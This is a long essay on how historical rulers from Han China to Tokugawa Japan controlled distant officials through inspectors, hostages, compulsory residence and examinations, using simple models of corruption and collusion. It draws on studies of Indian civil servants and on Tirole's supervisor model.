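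Xu and colleagues then used a survey in which 831 senior civil servants, politicians, journalists, business leaders and heads of civil society groups rated 1,471 officers on a scale from 1 to 5. Officers without a rival scored about 0.10 points lower for effectiveness. Having no rival changed where only some of them served, so the estimated effect of a home posting itself is larger, at 0.284 points, or 0.27 standard deviations. This is about half the gap between officers who had been suspended and those who had not. The standard error is 0.136, so the true effect could plausibly be close to zero or almost twice as large. The biggest difference, 0.479 points, was in officers' ability to resist illegitimate political pressure.

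These ratings are the opinions of elite respondents. The gap between home officers and others persisted when Xu and colleagues compared only ratings by the same respondent, so it did not arise simply because harsh raters met more home officers. Suspensions are a more objective measure, but they are rare. In records from 1980 to 2019, home officers were no more likely than others to be suspended on average, but they were more likely to be suspended in the more corrupt states.

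The lower ratings were also concentrated in those states. The gap was largest in Bihar, Rajasthan and Karnataka, while in Punjab, Uttar Pradesh and Kerala it was zero or reversed. In corrupt states, home officers did even worse when more of their fellow recruits came from the same state, which would make sense if they helped one another collude.

Frequent rotation did not solve the problem. The median posting lasted 14 months, yet the gap between home officers and outsiders did not close as they gained experience. In corrupt states, it was widest among the most senior. An officer who changes departments within his home state keeps the same relatives and political friends, and some of those friends could help him rise. *Social Proximity and Bureaucrat Performance* (2018), an earlier version of the work, found that incoming chief ministers, who head the state governments, tended to promote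 home officers from their own home district.

### Schools built by local officers

Bhavnani and Lee studied the same service and found that local officers did more good than outsiders. They used the service records of 4,793 officers to calculate the share of each district's officers who came from the state, weighted by time spent there. They compared that share with the change in the percentage of villages with a high school between the 1991 and 2001 censuses.

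Senior officers can lobby for the districts they want. Bhavnani and Lee therefore relied on officers in their first five years, because states often assigned them mechanically, for example by matching an alphabetical list of names to a numbered list of districts. Increasing the share of local officers by one standard deviation (27 percentage points) raised the share of villages with a high school by 0.6 percentage points. Only about 13 per cent of villages had one, so this was a 4.6 per cent improvement, or roughly eight more schools per decade in a typical district. Local officers had no clear effect on the spread of telephones, which the district administration did not control. This makes it less likely that the gain in schools arose merely because local officers were posted to districts that were developing faster.

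The benefit appeared only where people could complain effectively. Local officers made no detectable difference in districts where fewer than 20 per cent of people could read in 1971, or in districts where few newspapers circulated. Bhavnani and Lee think that informed voters put pressure on politicians, who can move an unhelpful officer to an unpleasant post. On this account, frequent transfers are partly a means of discipline, but politicians can also threaten to transfer an honest officer who refuses them a favour.

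Interviews in Bihar and older accounts of the service show why people disagree about outsiders. One person in Bihar complained that officers from southern India stole everything and took it home to Chennai. Outside officers described local colleagues who asked them to decide a case because kinship made it impossible for the colleagues to be objective.

### How both results can hold

The two studies measured different things and covered different officers. A new high school is easy to see and popular with voters, while the survey covered honesty and resistance to political pressure, which are much harder to observe. An officer could build more schools while steering the contracts to his relatives. Bhavnani and Lee studied officers posted in rural districts, and their method is most informative about the youngest, whereas everyone in the survey had served for at least eight years. Senior officers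 spend much of their time in state capitals, close to politicians.

The conflict between the averages also matters less than it seems, because both studies found that the effect of local ties depends on the place. Local ties affect several parts of the compliance condition (g ≤ pL + v). Friends and relatives give a local officer more opportunities for corruption, which raises g, but he may also care more about the people he governs, which would raise v.

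Suppose an outsider could gain 10 from corruption and has a reluctance of 3, while a local officer could gain 15 and has a reluctance of 5. Either would lose 40 if caught, and each stays honest if his reluctance plus his expected loss exceeds his gain. Where the chance of getting caught is 0.2, the expected loss is 8, so the outsider stays honest (11 against 10) but the local officer takes the money (13 against 15). Where newspapers and voters raise the chance to 0.3, the expected loss is 12 and the local officer stays honest too (17 against 15). His knowledge of the area then makes him the better official. Whether a study favoured outsiders or locals would therefore depend on which kind of district it mostly covered.

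This also makes the Chinese rule easier to defend for its time. Few Qing villagers could read, no voter could remove a governor, and the inspectors who watched magistrates were few and far away, so p was low nearly everywhere. Literacy in India has risen greatly since 1971. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) suggested that India's central and state governments discuss letting states experiment with a larger share of local IAS officers and track how they perform.

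## Inspectors and censors sent to watch officials

Most rulers could not rely on newspapers or voters to expose a dishonest governor, so they sent inspectors. An inspector could count the grain in a warehouse, compare tax receipts with the register and question villagers who would never reach the capital. These checks raised p, the chance of detection. But the inspector also worked out of the ruler's sight, so he could take a bribe from an official he had caught instead of reporting him.

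### The price of silence

Tirole (1986), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, modelled an organisation in which a principal relies on a supervisor to watch an agent, and the supervisor and the agent may strike a secret bargain. A simple version of his argument gives a condition for honest reporting. Suppose hiding an offence is worth x to the official, who will therefore pay up to x to hide it. Some of the bribe goes on keeping it secret, for example on a go-between's fee, and a share k survives. The inspector can then gain at most kx by staying silent, so his reward R for reporting must satisfy

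R ≥ kx

Suppose a governor would lose property and position worth 10,000 taels if an inspector reported him. If two-fifths of any bribe is lost in keeping it secret, k is 0.6 and the ruler must offer the inspector at least 6,000 taels. If the ruler doubles the penalty, the governor will pay twice as much for silence, and the minimum reward rises to 12,000. A harsher punishment can therefore fail to deter theft, because it makes the inspector easier to bribe. The ruler may be able to pay the reward out of confiscated property, but an execution raises no money.

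The official can also pay the inspector not to look at all. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add this possibility to Tirole's model and find that the principal can ignore it if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Inspecting a remote province was slow and expensive, so emperors probably had to worry about such bribes.

In Tirole's model, the supervisor can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Real inspectors could do both. A reward larger than any bribe also gives an inspector a reason to invent offences, or to extort money from an honest official by threatening to accuse him.

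### Junior inspectors over senior governors

In 106 BC, the Han court divided the empire outside the capital district into thirteen circuits and sent an inspector to each. According to de Crespigny's *An Outline of the Local Administration of the Later Han Empire*, an inspector earned 600 piculs (a measure of grain). The men he watched, who each governed a commandery of several counties, earned 2,000. The inspector reported directly to the imperial secretariat but could not punish anyone himself. By AD 2 the empire had 103 commanderies and kingdoms, so each inspector watched seven or eight.

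Low rank gave an inspector a lot to gain from doing his job well. The *Han shu*, the official history of the first half of the dynasty, describes a custom of recommending inspectors for promotion to commandery administrator after nine years, or sooner if they were outstanding. Promotion could more than triple an inspector's salary, so the court could offer him a large R without paying a bounty for each report. But he also had little authority, and de Crespigny writes that administrators could dispute his findings and often defy him.

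The court changed its mind several times about keeping inspectors at a low rank. In 8 BC, after ministers objected to junior men overseeing their superiors, it renamed the inspectors governors and raised their salaries to 2,000 piculs. It reversed the change three years later. Zhu Bo, the official who argued for the reversal, said inspectors had worked hard because their rank was low and their rewards were generous, while governors of ordinary ability would only protect their positions. The court brought back the governors in 1 BC, and Emperor Guangwu restored the inspectors in AD 42.

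The inspectors had meanwhile begun to coordinate troops, because rebels fled across commandery borders. Investigators in the commandery offices also took on more work. They had originally carried orders to the counties, but by the Later Han they supervised the county governments and helped to arrange taxes, labour service, recruitment and campaigns against bandits. It is convenient to give extra tasks to an inspector who travels regularly and already knows the local officials, but each one adds to the conduct of his own that he may want to hide.

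In 188, four years after a huge peasant rebellion, the minister Liu Yan recommended replacing inspectors, who were weak but posed little danger to the court, with stronger governors of ministerial rank. The court appointed three, including Liu Yan himself, who went to Yi province in the southwest. Nobody inspected the new governors. Liu Yan soon ruled Yi almost independently, and his son took over when he died in 194. De Crespigny notes that the new provincial governments tended to eliminate small rebellions but often became organised rivals of the central government. The dynasty was already losing control of its territory, so the governors probably hastened its collapse rather than caused it.

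### A year in the provinces

The Ming dynasty also used low-ranking inspectors but sent them on shorter missions. In 1382 its founder reorganised the censorate, the agency that investigated and impeached officials. It had 110 investigating censors, who ranked no higher than a county magistrate but could impeach the most senior officials and write directly to the emperor. Some served as regional inspectors, normally covering one province each for a year. They checked accounts and prisons, heard complaints and reviewed the performance of local officials. Charles Hucker's *The Censorial System of Ming China* (1966) is the standard study.

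A one-year mission makes collusion harder. The inspector and the official hardly know each other, neither can easily enforce a secret bargain, and next year's inspector may uncover it. The law also punished censors more severely than other officials for taking bribes. But in a province of 80 counties, an inspector with one year had only about four and a half days for each county, including travel. He had to rely on documents prepared by the people he was inspecting, much as a newly arrived magistrate relied on his clerks.

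Censors also came from the same educated class as the officials they watched, had passed the same examinations and belonged to the same factions. A censor might impeach an official for stealing or to remove a political opponent, and the emperor could not always tell which. He could ask the eunuch secret police to check, but they had their own enemies and might also make biased reports.

The Ming also repeated the Han experience in a milder form. From the fifteenth century the court sent senior officials to coordinate government in the provinces and gave them censorate titles so they could impeach local officials. These temporary missions became permanent posts, and under the Qing their holders were the regular provincial governors. But they did not become warlords, perhaps because the court kept transferring them and sending regional inspectors to watch them.

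### Charlemagne's envoys

Charlemagne, who ruled the Franks from 768 to 814, by contrast came to prefer inspectors of high rank. He governed through counts, most of them powerful landowners, and sent envoys called *missi dominici* to check on them. Under a reform of 802, a pair of envoys usually included a bishop or abbot and a count or other great layman. According to the Annals of Lorsch, written at about that time, Charlemagne no longer wanted to send poorer vassals from the palace because of bribes, so he chose great men who had no need to take gifts at the expense of the innocent.

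A poor envoy and a rich one can both gain kx by staying silent, but the money matters less to the rich one, and a count will find him harder to intimidate. But he also has less use for the ruler's reward, and he has estates, relatives and allies to protect. The Han could motivate an inspector by promising him the governorship of a commandery, which would hardly have tempted an archbishop.

Theodulf, later bishop of Orléans, toured southern Gaul as an envoy in about 798 and wrote a poem about what people offered him. One man, hoping to win a case, offered an antique silver vessel decorated with the deeds of Hercules. Theodulf claims that he refused such treasures but accepted fruit, eggs and bread so as not to offend. This is his own account of his honesty, but it suggests that litigants thought envoys could be bribed.

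Sending two inspectors can make their silence more expensive to buy. In the earlier example, a single inspector needed a reward of 6,000 taels. Suppose the ruler sends two and rewards whichever one reports first. The governor now has to bribe both and can offer each only 5,000, of which 3,000 survives, so a reward of 3,000 is enough. But this works only if the inspectors don't trust each other. Two who have travelled together for months may agree to share a bribe of 10,000, and the ruler needs to offer 6,000 again. Pairing a churchman with a layman may have made such deals less likely, since they had different superiors and careers, although they often came from the same noble families.

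Charlemagne's son Louis the Pious weakened the system by using local men. In 825 many of his envoys were archbishops inspecting their own church provinces alongside counts from the area. These envoys knew the local people and could work all year, but they were inspecting their own friends. Historians know the system mostly from royal instructions, so they know more about the envoys' duties than about how many dishonest counts the envoys removed.

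### An inquiry when the official leaves

The Spanish crown also used an inspection that every official could expect. When a governor or judge finished his term, another judge, often his successor, held a *residencia*, a public inquiry into his conduct. The judge announced the inquiry, invited complaints and questioned witnesses, while the departing official had to stay and answer. Many officials also had to find guarantors before taking office, which made fines harder to escape because there was money to pay them.

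A residencia drew on what people had learned from living under an official for years, which a visiting inspector wouldn't know. They were also somewhat safer, because he no longer governed them. But he could use his last months to settle with his victims or frighten them, and he might leave powerful friends behind. The successor who judged him could blame him for all the missing money or treat him gently for a fee, and knew that another newcomer would one day judge him too.

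A *visita* could begin while officials were still in their posts, often without warning. The visitor took testimony in secret and could examine a whole high court or viceroyalty. Secrecy encouraged frightened witnesses to speak, but also made it safer for an official's enemies to lie. A *visita* of the high court at Quito began in 1624 and lasted into the 1630s, partly because the visitor's own conduct provoked so many complaints.

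Juan de Palafox arrived in New Spain (Mexico) in 1640 as a bishop and visitor, or royal inspector. In 1642 he removed the viceroy on suspicion of disloyalty, with the crown's approval, and governed in his place for several months. He later quarrelled with the next viceroy and the Jesuits, and the crown recalled him. Unlike Liu Yan, he did not keep the province he had been sent to inspect. He had been able to remove a viceroy, but his power depended on a distant king's commission, and he had no army of his own.

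### Letters that only the emperor read

The Qing emperors tried to get several reports on the same official without sending anyone. Routine reports passed through government offices, where many people could read them before the emperor did. From the 1690s, Kangxi also invited a few trusted men to write to him privately about harvests, prices and the behaviour of local officials. His son Yongzheng greatly expanded the system. These private letters, called palace memorials, travelled in locked boxes, and the emperor wrote his replies on them in red ink.

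A governor could not know what his colleagues and subordinates had written about him. Suppose each of three officials has a 0.4 chance of reporting a governor's offence. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78, if they decide independently, but stays at 0.4 if they first agree on a common story. The locked boxes helped keep the reports separate, but could not stop the officials from talking to one another.

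Philip Kuhn's *Soulstealers* (1990) describes how the system handled a panic in 1768. Rumours spread from Zhejiang province that sorcerers were stealing people's souls by writing down their names or clipping the ends of their queues, the braids that the Qing dynasty's Manchu rulers required men to wear. Crowds attacked beggars and wandering monks. Local officials in Zhejiang investigated, found no sorcery and let suspects go, and the provincial authorities did not tell the emperor.

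Qianlong heard about it anyway that summer. Because cutting the queue was a traditional sign of rebellion, he suspected a plot against the dynasty, and he berated the governors for keeping quiet. They soon reported finding many sorcerers. Funihan, the governor of Shandong, sent confessions that named masters in other provinces, and the court told officials there to hunt for them. Confessions from several provinces seemed to support one another, but interrogators had obtained many of them by torture and already knew what the emperor expected.

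The governors' incentives explain much of this. Suppose a governor who reports no sorcerers has a 50% chance of a demotion that would cost him 5,000 taels. Honesty then costs him 2,500 taels on average. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, and discovery would cost him 10,000 taels, lying costs him only 1,000 on average. The emperor had made officials likely to be caught if they concealed sorcery and unlikely to be caught if they invented it.

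When ministers questioned the suspects again in Beijing, they found that their stories were not credible. Qianlong stopped the campaign in the autumn and demoted Funihan, who had falsely denied using torture. He also punished officials who had initially failed to report the scare. Through his private channels, the emperor had learned of a scare his governors preferred to hide, and he was able to test the prisoners' stories by bringing them to the capital. But the officials who hid the scare had been right to doubt the sorcery, and their silence had protected innocent people. Kuhn argues that Qianlong used the alleged plot to shake up a bureaucracy whose routines normally limited his control.

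### Why rulers kept changing their methods

Rulers kept returning to measures they had abandoned. They gave local officials freedom, sent inspectors to watch them, took over their work and then handed it back. They may have done this because each method failed in turn, but Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Local Bureaucracy in a Centralized State* that a ruler might alternate between methods even if his supervision worked perfectly.

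In one model, a ruler wants to use an official's local knowledge, prevent him from stealing and make him work hard. Supervision stops theft and shows the ruler how well the region is doing, but not how hard the official worked, because luck also affects the results. The ruler can motivate the official by threatening to take over his job after bad results, or by promising to stop supervising him after good ones. But carrying out either the threat or the promise would hurt the ruler, and he cannot bind himself to do it.

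The threat of direct control is more believable when the official's effort is worth more to the ruler. Suppose, for illustration, that the official's knowledge is worth 4 a year to the ruler and his effort another 3. A supervised official gives the ruler 7 if he works hard and 4 if he is idle. Direct control gives the ruler 0, because he loses both the knowledge and the effort. Suppose also that one year of direct control restores the threat and makes the official work hard for the next two. The ruler then gets 0, 7 and 7, an average of about 4.7, which is better than the 4 a year he would get by tolerating an idle official. If effort were worth only 1, the same cycle would give him 0, 5 and 5, an average of about 3.3. He would do better to tolerate idleness, and the official, knowing this, would not believe the threat.

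Rewards can work in a similar way. If an official steals 2 in a year without supervision, the ruler gets 2 that year and 7 in each of the two years of hard work, an average of about 5.3 a year. Liu and colleagues find that the promise can be easier to sustain when there is more to steal, because the official has a stronger reason to work for it.

The ruler starts by supervising an official who works hard, but must eventually reward or punish him. If effort matters enough, the ruler ends up alternating between supervision and direct control, or between supervision and freedom. Which pattern emerges can depend on the official's early results. If effort matters little, the ruler settles for a supervised but idle official. In the long run, the ruler cannot have hard work, local knowledge and honesty together.

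Modern evidence suggests that direct control wastes local knowledge. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, find that industrial policies imposed from above in China tended to suit local conditions poorly and did less for industrial growth. They also find that when the centre leaves decisions to local officials, competition between those officials distorts how policies spread, but they estimate that the harms of centralising policymaking have considerably outweighed the benefits. Liu and colleagues describe Chinese pollution campaigns, in which the central government shuts down factories when local officials fail to make them comply. It cannot keep the factories closed indefinitely, so it eventually returns discretion to the officials.

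The model fits their older examples less closely. The English East India Company legalised much of its employees' private trade between about 1660 and 1680, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a reward that encouraged captains to explore new ports. The company began to restrict the trade again in the 1760s, after conquest had given it Bengal's land taxes and made the captains' initiative less important. This supports the idea that a principal may tolerate private profit when he needs effort, but one long period of freedom followed by a crackdown is weak evidence of a cycle. The Han court's switches between inspectors and governors are also an unclear case, because the court was changing the office everywhere rather than rewarding or punishing particular officials.

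The model also assumes that supervision costs nothing and that nobody can bribe the supervisor, so it leaves out corrupt inspectors. If dishonest inspectors let officials steal, delegation is worth less to the ruler, and he loses less by taking direct control. But he can't govern a distant province in person, so taking direct control means sending somebody else to run it, as the Han court did when it sent Liu Yan to Yi province.

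## Hostages and compulsory residence at the capital

Rulers who could not watch a distant lord or governor often held his wife or son hostage at the capital. This raised L, what the official loses by being disloyal, rather than p, which inspectors raise. Some rulers also made the man himself live near the palace part of the time. The Tokugawa shoguns of Japan used both methods on almost every lord in the country for more than two centuries.

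### What a hostage adds to the penalty

A ruler usually hears of a rebellion soon after it starts, and he can kill the rebel's son whether or not the revolt later succeeds. The hostage therefore needs a separate term in the compliance condition. If H is what the hostage is worth to the lord, and q is the chance, in the lord's judgement, that the ruler would carry out the threat, the lord stays loyal when

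g ≤ pL + qH + v

with p, as before, standing for the chance that the revolt fails.

Suppose a lord without scruples would gain 100,000 gold coins by rebelling and lose 150,000 if he failed. With a 50% chance of failure, his expected loss is 75,000, so he rebels. Suppose the ruler also holds his heir, whom he values at 60,000. If the lord thinks there is a 50% chance that the ruler would kill the boy in response, his expected loss rises to 105,000 and he stays loyal. If he thinks the chance is only 20%, his expected loss is 87,000 and he rebels. He also rebels if he has other sons and values this one at 20,000, because his expected loss is only 95,000 even if he is certain that the boy will die.

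Hostages do less to prevent ordinary corruption. The ruler has to discover a theft before he can punish it, and few lords would believe he would kill a child over an inflated tax bill.

The threat has a weakness even against rebellion, because killing the hostage does not end the revolt. Amyx (1997), in *Sankin Kotai*, cites an objection by the eighteenth-century scholar Nakai Chikuzan. People would blame the shogun if he killed hostages after a lord broke his word, but there was no point in holding them if he would spare them. Nakai concluded that hostages were always a liability. But a ruler who holds hundreds of families has a reason to carry out one threat, since the other lords are watching. And a father who loves his son may hesitate to rebel even if he thinks the ruler is probably bluffing.

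Medieval Europeans used hostages to guarantee treaties, wartime promises and financial deals. Kosto (2012), in *Hostages in the Middle Ages*, finds that people commonly broke these agreements but rarely executed the hostages. King Stephen of England had won Devizes castle by threatening to hang the younger Roger, but he had less success at Newbury in 1152. John Marshal handed over his young son William as a hostage for a truce, then used the truce to resupply the castle there. According to a verse biography that William's family commissioned, John declared that he still had the hammer and anvil to make better sons. Stephen could not bring himself to hang the boy. John may have cared little for William, but a loving father who thought the king was bluffing would also have had good reason to say this.

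King John was more ruthless. In 1212, after a Welsh revolt, he reportedly hanged 28 Welsh hostages at Nottingham. The Welsh prince Llywelyn kept fighting and recovered most of the land he had lost. John had not killed Llywelyn's own son, who could be used to restrain his father only while alive. Magna Carta obliged John to return him in 1215.

Kosto also stresses that medieval hostages were given rather than taken. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) makes a related distinction between threats, which one side uses to get the better of a rival, and commitments, which both sides make to protect a relationship. A defeated lord may sincerely want peace but not be trusted. Handing over his heir makes his promise more believable, because a lord planning another revolt would be giving up much more than one who meant to keep the peace.

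### The lords of Japan

The lords of Japan's domains, the daimyo, inherited their positions rather than being appointed by the shogun. They had their own soldiers, and they taxed and judged their own subjects. The shogun could shrink, move or confiscate a domain, but he could not send out a new governor every three years as the Qing did. *Alternate Attendance Parades* (Clements, 2022) cites one historian who describes the daimyo as sovereigns under a superior sovereign, and another who denies that they were sovereign in any substantive sense, because their control was always conditional.

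Many lords offered relatives as hostages after Tokugawa Ieyasu won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600. The Shimazu of Satsuma, in the far southwest, had fought against him and were among the first to do so. Lords also began travelling to Edo to pay their respects. *All Roads Lead to Edo*, a 2020 article on the Japanese site Nippon.com, reports that the lords of Akita spent half of each year there until 1617. From about 1618, the usual pattern was a year in Edo followed by a year at home.

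Iemitsu, the third Tokugawa shogun, turned this custom into law. According to SamuraiWiki's *Sankin kotai*, a footnoted encyclopaedia article, the 1635 rule applied to the outer lords, whose families had not been Tokugawa vassals before Sekigahara. In 1642 the shogunate extended it to the hereditary vassals. Each year one group of lords arrived in Edo as another left. Lords near Edo later changed places every six months, while the lord of Tsushima, who managed relations with Korea, came only once every three years. About thirty lords, including the shogun's senior councillors, lived mainly in Edo.

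A lord's wife had to stay in Edo permanently. Under a rule of 1648, his heir travelled in the years when he did not, so one of them was always in the city. Later, heirs normally grew up in Edo and first saw their domains when they inherited them. For a time the shogunate also held relatives of the lords' chief retainers as hostages. It had demanded these relatives in 1610, according to *The Daimyo and Edo*. This gave a lord's most important followers their own reason not to join a revolt.

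Guards at highway checkpoints looked for guns going into Edo and women leaving it. Guns could arm a rising in the city, and a woman travelling without permission might be a lord's wife escaping before her husband rebelled. The guards therefore helped the shogun keep his hostages and could warn him early of a revolt. The shogunate also fixed each lord's route, so a procession on the wrong road would have attracted attention.

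Amyx argues that the lords benefited too. During the civil wars, they had exchanged hostages with their neighbours, but a lord had only one wife and a few children to pledge. If he sent each son to a different neighbour, he had less to lose by betraying any one of them. With all the families in Edo, a single wife and heir could guarantee his good behaviour towards everyone. An attack on the city would also endanger the other lords' families, giving those lords a reason to stop it.

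This is a good explanation of why lords might have accepted the system, but it is hard to confirm. Amyx takes the fact that no lord formally tested the system as evidence of its stability. The lords may have kept the peace for other reasons, though, such as the shogun's power to confiscate their domains. Because nobody tested the threat, we also don't know whether a shogun would have carried it out.

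### Expense, surveillance and an Edo childhood

The most detailed accounts come from Tosa, a large domain on the island of Shikoku. In 1688 its budget was 3,953 kan of silver (a kan was about 3.75 kilograms). The journey cost 300 kan (8 per cent of the total) and the Edo mansion cost 1,422 kan (36 per cent). Repayments to merchants in Osaka and Edo took 1,042 kan (26 per cent).

SamuraiWiki says that domains typically spent 40 to 70 per cent of their budgets on costs related to attendance. Tosa's accounts give nearly the same range, from 44 per cent for the journey and mansion to 70 per cent with the loans included. The 70 per cent figure is probably too high, since some of the debt may have had other causes. Even 44 per cent overstates the extra burden, because a lord would have kept an expensive household wherever he lived. Amyx's figure of over half is a share of tax income, not of total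 spending. Costs also varied widely. In 1831 the lord's journey alone took 32 to 43 per cent of Wakayama domain's revenue.

The shogunate repeatedly told the lords to spend less, although the idea that the shoguns meant to ruin them goes back at least to the scholar Ogyū Sorai (1666–1728). Rules of 1711 allowed the largest domains a little over 400 men in a procession, plus 15 to 20 on horseback. Tosa had sent more than 2,800 people in 1697, and another domain, Kaga, sometimes sent 2,500. The lords caused part of the expense themselves, because they wanted to look at least as grand as their rivals. Whatever the shoguns intended, money that lords spent on processions and mansions could not pay for an army, which made a revolt less likely to succeed.

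In 1722 the shogun Yoshimune cut the time lords had to spend in Edo from one year in every two to six months, in return for payments of rice. He restored the old requirement about eight years later. The lords' wives and heirs stayed in Edo throughout, and no lord rebelled. This suggests that peace did not depend on making the lords themselves spend so long in the city, though eight years without a rebellion is weak evidence.

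Compulsory residence also made the lords easier to watch. *Domain Estates*, another Nippon.com article, says that the shogunate kept the families in Edo under constant surveillance. The shogunate could question a lord during his year in Edo, but it learned much less about what he did at home. Clements cites research showing that from the mid-eighteenth century the shogunate could not enforce the dates of attendance, and lords came when it suited them.

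The journeys could even strengthen a lord in his own domain. On their way to Edo, the Shimazu lords stopped at a village of potters descended from captives their armies had brought from Korea in the 1590s. Clements uses fifteen eyewitness accounts from 1677 to 1714 to describe the banquets, dances and exchanges of gifts there. She argues that the lord was displaying his power to his own subjects at the start of a trip that was supposed to show his submission to the shogun.

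An heir who grew up in Edo knew few people in the domain he would rule, so his local ties were weak, like those of a Chinese magistrate barred from serving in his home area. He also grew up among other lords' sons, which may have made him more reluctant to fight them. Many of his retainers knew the city too. Vaporis (2005) estimates in *Lordly Pageantry* that 250,000 to 300,000 people lived in the domains' Edo compounds in the early eighteenth century. He argues in a later book, *Tour of Duty*, that alternate attendance helped create a national culture. In *Book review*, a post on a personal blog, ahorbinski (2011) objects that Vaporis too often treats correlation as causation.

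A shared culture did not necessarily make people loyal to the shogun, either. Fujino Kainan, a samurai from western Japan, studied at the leading academy in Edo and later ran his domain's school. His domain had supported the shogunate, but when civil war broke out in 1868, he persuaded it to join the winning side in order to survive.

### Skanderbeg and the sons of Vlad Dracul

The Ottomans had already found that a boy who grew up at court could become a dangerous enemy. An Albanian lord who had submitted to the sultan sent his son Gjergj Kastrioti, born in about 1405, to court as a hostage. There the son became a Muslim, trained as a soldier and acquired the name Skanderbeg. His father rebelled in about 1430 and lost much of his land, but the sultan kept Skanderbeg in his service. After the father died in 1437, the sultan did not restore the family's lands to Skanderbeg.

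In November 1443, a Hungarian-led army defeated the Ottomans near Niš, in modern Serbia. Skanderbeg deserted them with about 300 Albanian horsemen. He took the fortress of Krujë, reportedly with a forged order, and returned to Christianity. He held out against Ottoman armies, some led by sultans, until he died in 1468.

Twenty years or so at court had taught Skanderbeg how the Ottomans fought, but had not made him give up his claim to his father's lands. A village boy from the Ottoman levy usually had no such claim. Skanderbeg was also no longer useful as a hostage after his father died, because the sultan had no one left to restrain by holding him. The sultan might have kept his loyalty by giving him the lands, though that would have put him back among his relatives and allies.

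The same upbringing could also produce a loyal ally. In the early 1440s, Vlad Dracul, the ruler of Wallachia in modern Romania, left two sons with the sultan. He sent troops against the Ottomans in 1444 anyway, and the sultan spared the boys. One of them, Vlad the Impaler, later became prince of Wallachia and went to war with the Ottomans. His brother Radu marched with the Ottoman army in 1462 and replaced him as prince. A ruler thus had another reason to spare hostages, because he might later need someone with a good claim to a rebel's throne.

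### The release of 1862

In 1862 the shogunate told the lords to come to Edo only once every three years, and allowed some of them to stay for just 100 days. It also let their wives and heirs go home. By some estimates, as many as 360,000 people left the city during the 1860s. The domain of Chōshū defied the shogunate, which failed to subdue it in 1866. The last shogun gave up his powers in 1867, and forces led by Satsuma and Chōshū defeated his supporters in the civil war that began in 1868.

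Amyx calls the relaxation a "mortal blow", because lords who no longer had to attend in Edo could gather in Kyoto and plot. But the shogunate was already losing control before it released the hostages. Commodore Perry's American fleet arrived in 1853, and the shogunate's concessions to foreigners damaged its authority. Lords also had to pay for coastal defences, which was harder while they were spending time and money on attendance. The foreign threat therefore weakened the shogunate and also gave it a reason to relax the rule, so the weakening and the relaxation would probably have happened close together even if neither had caused the other.

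Satsuma's behaviour is the best evidence that holding hostages had already become much less effective. In the winter of 1861–62, its officials reportedly burned down the domain's Edo mansion to give their young lord, Shimazu Tadayoshi, an excuse not to attend. In the spring of 1862, his father led about 1,000 soldiers to Kyoto, and then escorted an imperial envoy to Edo to demand reforms. The shogunate relaxed the attendance requirement a few months later.

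The relaxation may still have hastened the shogunate's fall, since it removed the threat to lords' families just when some lords were considering revolt. But most lords did not rebel in the next few years, so getting their families back was not enough to turn them against the shogun. Because the shogunate released all the families at once, historians cannot compare lords who recovered their families with similar lords who did not.

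In 1864 the shogunate tried to restore the old rules. Many lords made excuses, and forcing them to send their families back would have required the kind of war that the hostages were supposed to prevent. Tadayoshi never attended, pleading illness, foot injuries and a need for the hot springs of Kagoshima.

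## Examinations and moral training

A lord whose son was held in Edo had reason to obey the shogun even if he felt no loyalty to him. Chinese emperors wanted officials who would also obey out of conviction, and for centuries they chose many of their senior officials through examinations on Confucian texts. Such examinations can identify able people, instil values during the years of study they require, and give local elites a stake in the regime by offering them a chance of office.

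Each effect should leave different evidence. If examinations select for ability, the men who pass should govern better than men chosen in other ways. If they instil values, graduates should behave better even where nobody can check on them, which would mean a higher v. If they give elites a stake, people who still hope to pass should behave better than people who have lost that hope, regardless of what either group believes.

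### From the Sui to 1905

Historians often date the first examinations to 605, under the Sui dynasty. The Tang held them only in the capital and on a small scale, but the Song (960–1279) greatly expanded them. The Mongol Yuan dynasty at first did without them, then revived them in 1313 with the commentaries of the philosopher Zhu Xi (1130–1200) as the orthodox interpretation of the Confucian classics. Zhu Xi taught that people improve themselves morally through study, and that good government depends on this effort.

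The syllabus changed several times after that (Elman 2014, *Late Traditional Chinese Civilization in Motion, 1400–1900*). The Ming removed poetry in 1370–71, the Qing restored it in 1756, and from 1787 candidates had to know all five of the ancient classics. But Zhu Xi's reading of the Four Books, which include the sayings of Confucius, remained official.

Under the Ming and Qing, a candidate who passed the local examinations became a licentiate, exempt from some taxes and from corporal punishment but not yet entitled to a post. Every three years, licentiates could take the provincial examination. Those who passed could hold lower offices and take the metropolitan examination in the capital, which was followed by a final ranking in the palace. Elman estimates that around the year 1500, some 1.5 million men competed at the local level, 75,000 at the provincial level and 6,000 in Beijing.

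The odds were poor at every stage. According to *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015), at least two million men competed for about 30,000 licentiate places each time in the mid-Qing, a success rate of roughly 1.5 per cent. *History of Education and Literacy in China* puts the rate at 1 in 100 for the provincial examination and 1 in 30 for the metropolitan one. The 112 national examinations of the Qing produced about 27,000 graduates, or some 240 each time, with an average age of about 35. Candidates could try as often as they liked, and some were still taking the local examination in their eighties.

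The examinations had some strengths as a test of ability. Clerks recopied the essays so that examiners could not recognise a candidate's handwriting, and most men could enter. But a candidate's family had to be able to spare him from work for years. Sng cites a count in which 37.2 per cent of the top Qing graduates came from commoner families, though commoners included merchants and landowners. Elman finds that peasants, artisans and traders, who made up 90 per cent of the population, were not among the highest graduates.

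Clans sometimes paid for the schooling of promising boys from poorer families. A graduate might then owe his career to relatives who wanted help with a lawsuit or a tax bill, so the examinations could strengthen the family ties that the rule of avoidance was meant to weaken.

Marking was also less reliable than the precautions suggest. Examiners had too many essays to read each one carefully, and Elman calls the final rankings "very haphazard". In one mid-nineteenth-century scheme, candidates used code words that let examiners recognise their essays even after the essays had been copied.

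### Belief and a good essay

A typical question gave a line from the Four Books, and the candidate explained it in an "eight-legged essay", a fixed form built around paired passages. An examiner could judge from the essay whether the candidate knew how a loyal minister should behave, but not whether he would behave that way.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 candidates sincerely believe what they write. If sincere and insincere candidates pass at the same rate, a fifth of the graduates will be sincere, the same share as among the candidates. If sincere candidates study harder, and 3 per cent of them pass compared with 2 per cent of the others, there will be 6 sincere graduates and 16 insincere ones. The sincere share then rises only from 20 to 27 per cent.

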